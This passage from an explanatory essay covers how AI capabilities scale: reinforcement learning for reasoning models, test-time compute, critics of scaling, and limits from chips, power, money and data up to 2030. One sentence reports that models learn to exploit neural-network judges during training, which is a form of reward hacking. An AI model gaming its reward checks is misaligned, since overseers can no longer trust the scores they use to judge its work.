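2. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for keeping to the required format. It compared mathematical results with the known solution and ran computer code on test cases.
3. For each question, the learning algorithm subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's own reward, and divided the result by their standard deviation. Researchers call this number the advantage.
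4. The algorithm made the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. A model with a 5 per cent chance per attempt gets at least one of 16 right 56 per cent of the time, but a model with a 0.1 per cent chance does so less than 2 per cent of the time.

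The reward depended on the result and the format, not on the quality of the reasoning. Even so, over 10,400 training steps the model's answers grew steadily longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length late in training, both length and accuracy jumped.

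DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, because in large-scale training models learn to exploit such judges. This limits the method in science, because a program can check a numerical result or a formal proof but cannot easily check whether a hypothesis is worth a year's work.

### Spending more compute on each question

OpenAI had presented its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows that o1's accuracy on AIME rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of the compute used to answer. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12 per cent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. It reached 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a trained scoring program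 chose among 1,000.

Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the right answer will nearly always win the vote. If it is right 20 per cent of the time but gives the same wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, more votes only make the wrong result more certain. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) report that voting raised the score of Minerva, an earlier Google model, from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the gains stopped before 100 samples.

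A scoring program can find a correct answer even when most of the answers are wrong, if it scores the correct one highest. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Under that limit, it scored 213 points with carefully selected submissions and would have averaged 156 with random ones. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could write better programs than the 50 submitted, but OpenAI could not reliably identify them.

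In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether inference compute can replace a larger model. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise its own answers or to score the steps of a solution. They sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved them. They then compared the smaller model with one about 14 times larger that answered each problem once, giving both the same total compute for training and use.

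Within the same total compute budget for training and use, the smaller model can generate many more tokens per answer. Each token takes six operations per parameter in training and two in use. If T is the number of training tokens and U is the number of tokens the larger model generates in use, the smaller model can generate 14 + 39 × T/U times as many tokens as the larger one. That is 53 times as many if U equals T, but only 18 times as many if U is ten times T. The more heavily the models are used, the less the smaller one can lengthen its answers within the same budget.

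The smaller model often did better on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little, and more pretraining was the better use of compute. The experiment suggests that extra inference compute helps most with problems a model can already sometimes solve. It predates most work on training models to reason at length, so it does not set a fixed limit on what inference compute can do.

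### Returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage of training, using more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors (GPU-hours). Unlike loss, a success rate cannot improve beyond a fixed limit, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

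R is the success rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For example, let R₀ be 20 per cent, A be 60 per cent, B be 1 and C_mid be 10,000 GPU-hours. The model reaches 40 per cent after 10,000 hours, 52 per cent after 40,000 and 56 per cent after 100,000, so the last 60,000 hours add only 4 points.

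The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another. This is good evidence that returns to reinforcement learning can be predicted, although the held-out problems used to fit the curve came from the same collection as the training problems.

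The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods did better at small budgets but had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared methods on short runs would have chosen the wrong one. Scale also raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model used. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but improved the final results.

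Predicting where a curve will flatten is harder. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, took the first 200 steps of two training runs and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the team extended the runs to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and programming flattened out. The predictions were good for mathematics but much worse for programming and planning. Early results may therefore not show whether a ceiling is near, especially on tasks unlike those used in training.

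### What further gains cost

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord compares the gains from spending compute on reinforcement learning and on inference. On OpenAI's charts for o1, the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for inference. Because the axes are logarithmic, reinforcement learning needs the square of the increase in compute that inference needs for the same gain. Ord's rough estimates are as follows.

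| Gain | Increase in inference compute | Increase in reinforcement-learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3, its successor | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| From 20% to 80% on a typical reasoning test | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| One GPT generation (100 times the pretraining compute) | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The early gains took little extra compute because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to this point, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before further scaling of reinforcement learning required large increases in total compute.

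Extra inference compute costs money every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the recent improvement came from this extra compute. His example is Anthropic's move from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7, its first reasoning model. At equal answer length, 3.7 was only somewhat better, and most of its gain came from reasoning for about 30 times as long. But 3.6 could not make good use of such long answers. Reinforcement learning made the extra inference compute useful, so the contributions of training and inference are hard to separate.

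OpenAI's charts give reasonable support to the first two rows of the table, although they mostly show results from one mathematics competition. The charts have few labels, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the horizontal axis on the o3 chart probably shows only the compute used for reasoning training. Support for the last row is much weaker, because it combines Ord's reading of the charts with earlier estimates of how inference compute trades off against training compute, one of which came from board games.

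Part of the difference in slope may come from answers getting longer during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. In that case, a method that kept answers short could greatly reduce the compute that reinforcement learning appears to need.

Ord also assumed that progress from pretraining had stalled, but in 2026 OpenAI's loss fell quickly and the ECI kept climbing. His price estimates may still be right, since companies could have paid more, improved their methods or returned to pretraining. But those estimates weren't enough to predict a slowdown in AI as a whole.

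### A faster trend, mostly on checkable tasks

To test whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier scores and checked how well each predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task length and an index of mathematics tests), a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish that progress has settled at a new constant rate.

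Epoch AI's two kinds of model also differ in more than one way. Within a few months, companies increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had their models write out their reasoning, so the trend lines cannot show how much each change contributed. The speed-up was also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. WeirdML V2 was the one measure on which progress did not speed up, possibly because it tests models under conditions that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The faster rate may therefore not apply to research tasks whose results are hard to check.

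### More scale or a new idea?

*o1 a technical primer* presents o1 as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson, because o1 combines search with learning. The model learns through reinforcement to search for solutions in its written reasoning, without a hand-coded search procedure. On this account, OpenAI found another way to use compute, and performance improved smoothly with more of it, as it had in pretraining.

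The small amount of compute first used for reinforcement learning supports the other interpretation, that the gain came from a new method of using compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, 3.75 per cent more pretraining would have reduced the distance from the loss floor by less than 1 per cent. It is very unlikely that this would have raised the AIME score by 62 points.

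How well reinforcement learning works still depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted puzzle scores after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The team found the same pattern with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

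This supports Pachocki's claim that pretraining creates abilities which post-training then draws out, at least for small models with the same architecture and post-training. But the best division of compute shifted as budgets grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, the optimal share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent. Further pretraining brought diminishing returns once the model was a good enough starting point for reinforcement learning.

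Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. One way to find out is to give a model many attempts at the same problems before and after training. Suppose a base model solves problem A 50 per cent of the time and problem B 1 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 25.5 to 45 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

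Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in most of their comparisons, especially in mathematics. The opposite happened on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved. Training on mathematics raised success on BoxNet from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt, and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. When they sorted solutions by strategy, they found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used one that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model. These strategies may not be new, because one that the base model uses in 5 per cent of its answers has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

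Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught a chess model to play correct moves on hard puzzles that it had almost never played before, though it also made some wrong moves more likely. For a forecaster, whether a correct method was rare or absent before training may matter less than it seems. A model that finds the right method once in a thousand attempts is of little use to a scientist who cannot check a thousand answers. Making the model reliable is a real gain in ability, even if the base model could already find the method occasionally.

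### The case that scale is not enough

Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who now runs the start-up Adaption Labs, has for several years questioned the value of ever larger models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. She notes that Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and that Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker finds a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. He also summarises her objection that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining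 loss, not what a model can do.

These comparisons are strong evidence against using parameter counts to measure ability, but weaker evidence against scaling compute. Parameters are only one part of scale, as Chinchilla showed by outperforming the larger Gopher, and the newer models also had better methods and data. Showing that size no longer helps would require giving a small and a large model the same modern training and finding that they perform about equally. Khatri and colleagues found that the larger model did better when both were trained with reinforcement learning.

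Hooker's position is also narrower than her title suggests. In an early 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, she says that "just making the model bigger is done". She accepts that pretraining may still bring some gains, but doubts that anyone will make their model four times larger in the next year. She still sees promise in reinforcement learning and inference compute because they bring larger gains for less compute. In her view, progress therefore depends more on the ability to innovate than on owning the most processors. Most of the evidence on early reasoning models fits this view, although Ord's estimates suggest that the period of large gains for little compute does not last. Her company builds models that adapt as people use them, so she has a commercial interest in the argument.

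Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to start the modern use of scale in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by the news site Transformer, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This could be true even if loss continues to fall as scaling laws predict. If computers are already enormous, the next hundredfold increase costs far more than the last one, while a good idea may cost no more than before, so ideas become the better investment. The training method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an example of such an idea, though it still needed a base model trained on a big computer.

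Transformer's article raises a deeper worry, that these systems need far more experience than people do to learn a skill. The writer passed her driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes strange mistakes, and language models have read a great deal about driving but cannot drive. A language model's parameters also stop changing after training, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as a person does. These are serious limitations if research often means learning from a few expensive experiments. More compute might compensate by giving the model broader knowledge to start from, but the curves for loss and reasoning tests don't measure whether it does.

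The computer scientist Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, goes further, saying of large language models (LLMs), "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He objects to the training task itself, because a model that predicts every word or pixel must also model details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. His alternative, called JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract description that omits unnecessary details, and predicts that description instead. A second system would use JEPA to simulate possible actions before choosing one, then act and learn from the results. A robot running V-JEPA 2, an early version from Meta, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

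LeCun's argument is strongest for the physical world. In a video of a tree, the movement of each leaf is mostly noise, and a robot rarely needs to predict it. Text is a compressed description that people wrote to record what mattered to them, so predicting it wastes less effort on noise. The argument is less persuasive for long tasks. Transformer reports that supporters of world models blame poor planning in language models on a weak understanding of cause and effect. But the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has risen steeply since GPT-4. This makes it much harder to defend a forecast that they will fail at long tasks, though it does not prove that they understand cause and effect in the sense LeCun intends.

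Many researchers shared these doubts in 2025. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about three-quarters of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is good evidence that belief in scale was not the consensus of the field, but weaker evidence on whether scaling will produce AGI, because most results from reasoning models came later. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on long reasoning, so two respondents with the same expectations could have answered differently.

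### How long a new paradigm might take

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replies to the sceptics that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it need not be far away. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, and modern deep learning, by his dating, was sixteen. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If *a* years have passed since an advance, the chance of waiting at least *t* more for one as important is a/(a + t). The median wait is then nine years for an advance as important as the transformer and sixteen for one as important as deep learning. By the same formula, there is a 25 per cent chance that the first will arrive within three years, and the same chance that the second will arrive within about five.

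This usefully corrects anyone who assumes that needing a new paradigm puts AGI decades away. But the numbers describe the wait for some advance of that size, and AGI might need a particular one, or several. The rule also considers only elapsed time. In Alexander's list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 from modern deep learning. Hooker says that neural networks finally worked in 2012 because of graphics processors, so the idea had to wait for hardware. That supports Alexander's case, because he expects companies to train any promising new design quickly on the computers they already have. But it also shows that the wait depends on what is missing.

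Alexander also argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an older method stopped converting compute into results efficiently. Companies have little reason to take risks on new designs while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, they would try the proposals already available, and after a few months scaling would resume where it had left off. A forecaster could then extrapolate the present trend even if today's models never become AGI.

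Reasoning models support Alexander's argument if Ord is right that they took over when pretraining slowed. But this is only one case, and companies could build on existing base models when they found the method. A design that had to learn from physical action might need different data and years of engineering. Alexander gives no strong evidence that the delay would last only months. He also replaces the claim that known methods are sufficient with a forecast that researchers will keep finding new ones in time.

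### The record on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are a rare case in which critics of scale set a challenge in advance. François Chollet published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising past solutions should be little help. When o1 appeared, ARC Prize asked in *OpenAI o1 results* why the model's scores were only modest when it did so well on other tests. Ord reads later results as showing that OpenAI's reasoning models improved from about 20 to 80 per cent on the first version with roughly 100 times as much inference compute.

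ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places the solver in small interactive environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best model at release scored 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day on a different harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in context.

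This record shows that systems built around language models can learn the rules of unfamiliar environments like these. It is also a reason not to treat a very low score as evidence of a lasting limit, since this one lasted about half a year. Within this test, such models can now learn from a little experience, although part of the sceptics' complaint was that they could not.

The record does not show that scale was enough. Between March and September, companies changed their methods as well as their compute, and they could also prepare their models for this kind of task once the format was public. The model was the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point difference between them came from the surrounding software. Sutskever and Hooker expect progress to come from new methods, so neither has to change their view much. A set of small computer environments doesn't test LeCun's claim about learning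 from the physical world. A robot that learned household work as quickly as a person would be a better test.

Scores from models whose training is known could give better evidence of what caused the rise. A company that has kept its March base model could give it the September post-training and harness, then run ARC-AGI-3 again. If the old base model came close to the new score, better methods after pretraining would explain most of the rise. If it stayed near zero, the new pretraining would explain much of the rise, and the company would then have to separate the effect of the pretraining's size from that of its data.

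## Whether compute and data can keep growing

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning all need more compute to bring further gains, so a forecast from scaling assumes that developers can keep adding it. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2024, when Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how long this could last. It concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, will probably be feasible by 2030. The study covers only what is technically possible, not whether anyone will pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, also projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030.

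The table compares the ceilings from the 2024 study with more recent growth rates. Several of these rates come from Epoch AI's pages *AI scaling* and *AI data centers*, both updated in November 2026.

| Input | Recent growth a year | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 3-fold at OpenAI, 4-fold at Anthropic | no estimate |
| Chips | 2.5-fold (new capacity worldwide) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
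| Electricity | 2.3-fold (largest single site) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰, using many sites |
| Training data | 2.7-fold | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Length of a run | 1.2-fold | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in units of the H100, the Nvidia chip behind the surge of 2023. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. Based on the 2024 study's figures, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of about 22 million H100s, slightly more than the total sold by the end of 2025.

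Even if the world's stock of AI chips only doubled each year, it would reach 640 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and the run would need only about 3 per cent of them. New capacity has grown faster, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though that is well below the roughly 6-fold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

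A large run also needs many chips in one place, or very good connections between sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training uses 40 per cent of that, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 50 times GPT-4's compute, in about 26 days.

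The 2024 study estimates electricity needs by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. The chips, cooling and other equipment needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts (GW).

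The United States generated an average of 477 GW of electricity in 2023, so the country has enough. Getting several gigawatts to a single data centre is harder, because recent large power stations took about five years to build. Developers can avoid part of this problem by spreading a training run over several sites. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 because the model needed more compute than one cluster could supply, according to the company's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

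Developers have since obtained power quickly. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. It also finds that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and inference, so a company would need about 18 GW in total to devote 6 GW to one training run. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and growing from there to 18 GW by 2030 would not be unusually fast. A company whose sites open late could still run short of electricity, but power looks less likely to prevent the 2030 run than it did in 2024.

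### Money

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. As of June 2026, capital spending by five of the largest technology companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI.

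More of the money therefore has to come from lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have provided or committed nearly $50 billion in debt. A separate company uses $34.5 billion of this debt to buy chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of these chips, covers losses on $30 billion. Lenders charge 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without this protection, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the rest.

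Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the speed of this borrowing supports that conclusion. But most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's future revenue, so the deal is weaker evidence of confidence in AI than its size suggests. Revenue has grown quickly so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026, 3.5 times as much as at the start of the year.

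Growth at this pace cannot last long. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's supply triples, so within five years they use about 80 per cent of it. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply.

Chips give about 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year, so quadrupling the supply of new compute every year would require spending to rise by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1, annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. A forecast that continued scaling will transform the economy in later years is therefore partly circular, because the transformation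 would have to fund the scaling.

A slowdown in spending would not stop progress, because companies with a constant budget would still add better chips every year.

### Data and training time

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives a rough estimate of the data a large run needs. Putting that ratio into C = 6ND gives D = √(20C/6) tokens, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. Data has to grow only as the square root of compute, so quadrupling the compute requires twice the data.

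In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by half. Images, video and sound might triple the supply. Developers can also train on good text more than once, though a model learns less from a repeated page than from a new one. The 820 trillion tokens are near the bottom of the estimated range. If much of the web is too low in quality to use, human text alone will not be enough.

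Training on more data does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

Synthetic data, text that models write for training, could make up for a shortage of human-written data. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics by practising on its own solutions. Based on such results, Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute could keep growing even if people supplied new data much more slowly.

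The argument is convincing where a program can check the answers, because the check adds information the model did not have. It is less convincing for history, medicine or field biology, where a model's mistakes can pass into the next model's training text. Even for checkable tasks, people have to design the problems and the environments in which models practise. Epoch AI considers this work, which takes time, one of the limits on post-training.

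Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days, and GPT-4 probably took about 100. Training runs have lengthened by 20 per cent a year since 2010. Epoch AI doubts that they will exceed a year, because a developer who starts a long run early cannot use later improvements in method.

In a simple model, methods improve at a continuous rate g and a developer cannot change them during a training run. For a fixed finishing date, a run of length d produces effective compute proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is greatest when d = 1/g. Faster progress in methods therefore favors shorter runs. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, g is 0.92 and the best length is about 13 months. If they improved 5-fold a year, it would be about 7 months.

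The time each training step takes also limits how much computation a run can do in a given period. In each step, data has to pass through all the layers of the network and back before the next step can begin. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text contributes little. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap a run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, well above the 2030 forecast.

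### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. This looked to many people like the end of scaling, particularly because GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

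But GPT-4.5 may have done about as well as people should have expected from its compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, was on or above that trend. Applying a trend from Meta's models to OpenAI's is risky, but this is some evidence that returns to pretraining had not collapsed.

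Developers had meanwhile gained a cheaper way to improve models than more pretraining. Until late 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, spending on pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold saving is rough and depends on the test.

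OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, more post-training data and more time, while Anthropic was winning customers with its programming models. OpenAI also lacked spare chips. Continuing the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed about half of them for three months. He calls this "pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed the chips for customers and experiments.

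The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The reduction in training compute was also hard to repeat. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months, and developers could no longer scale it up without greatly increasing total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

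### What outsiders know about the models of 2026

Whether this happened is uncertain, because Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025. The available figures are guesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who speculates from Anthropic's total chip supply that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. In 2025, You had told Transformer that he expected no pretraining run of that size before 2027.

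Mythos is priced at about five times its predecessor, and Todd infers that it may be five times as large. If so, its training compute could have grown 5-fold if Anthropic used the same amount of text, or 25-fold if the text grew in proportion to the model. Prices also depend on demand, and the cost of renting AI chips, which usually falls by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in the four months before Todd wrote.

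If Greenblatt's guess is correct, the largest runs grew 50-fold in the three years after GPT-4, or about 3.6-fold a year. They would then have to grow about 3.1-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, so the 2024 forecast could still be met. If the largest runs are actually three times larger or smaller than Greenblatt guessed, the required rate would be 2.4-fold or 3.9-fold a year, respectively.

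### How much a slowdown would delay new abilities

If an ability needs F times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the ability arrives after log F / log g years. The table gives the wait for a thousandfold increase. The middle column adds improvement in methods at 2.5-fold a year, the rate from earlier estimates. The last column uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that 88 per cent of this improvement depends on growing compute, and assumes that this part shrinks with the logarithm of compute growth.

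| Growth of training compute a year | Compute alone | With better methods | If better methods depend on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 4-fold | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 3.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 2-fold | 10.0 years | 4.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.3-fold (constant budget, better chips) | 26 years | 5.9 years | 14 years |

A slowdown from 5-fold to 2-fold growth delays the ability by almost six years if methods stop improving, but by only about a year and a half if they keep improving at the old rate. GPT-5 is good evidence that a better method can make up for missing compute at least once. It is weaker evidence that methods would keep improving through a long shortage, because OpenAI was spending more on experiments at the time. A company short of chips would have to cut those experiments, so the last column is more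 plausible than the middle one for a severe slowdown.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year for two more years and 2-fold a year after that, with no change in methods. For an ability that needs 1,000 times today's compute, the first two years bring a 25-fold increase and the remaining 40-fold takes another 5.3 years, so the ability arrives about three years later than it would if 5-fold growth continued. An ability that needs only ten times today's compute arrives in less than a year and a half, before the slowdown begins.

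## Forecasts of science that assume scaling

Forecasting science from compute requires a rule for converting one into the other. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) offers the most literal rule, by estimating how much compute a model needs before an expert can no longer tell its writing from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu developed the method at Epoch AI and named it the Direct Approach because it starts directly from a scaling law. The most developed earlier method compared AI training with biological milestones such as the human brain, and its estimates of the necessary compute spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude.

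### Papers that pass as real

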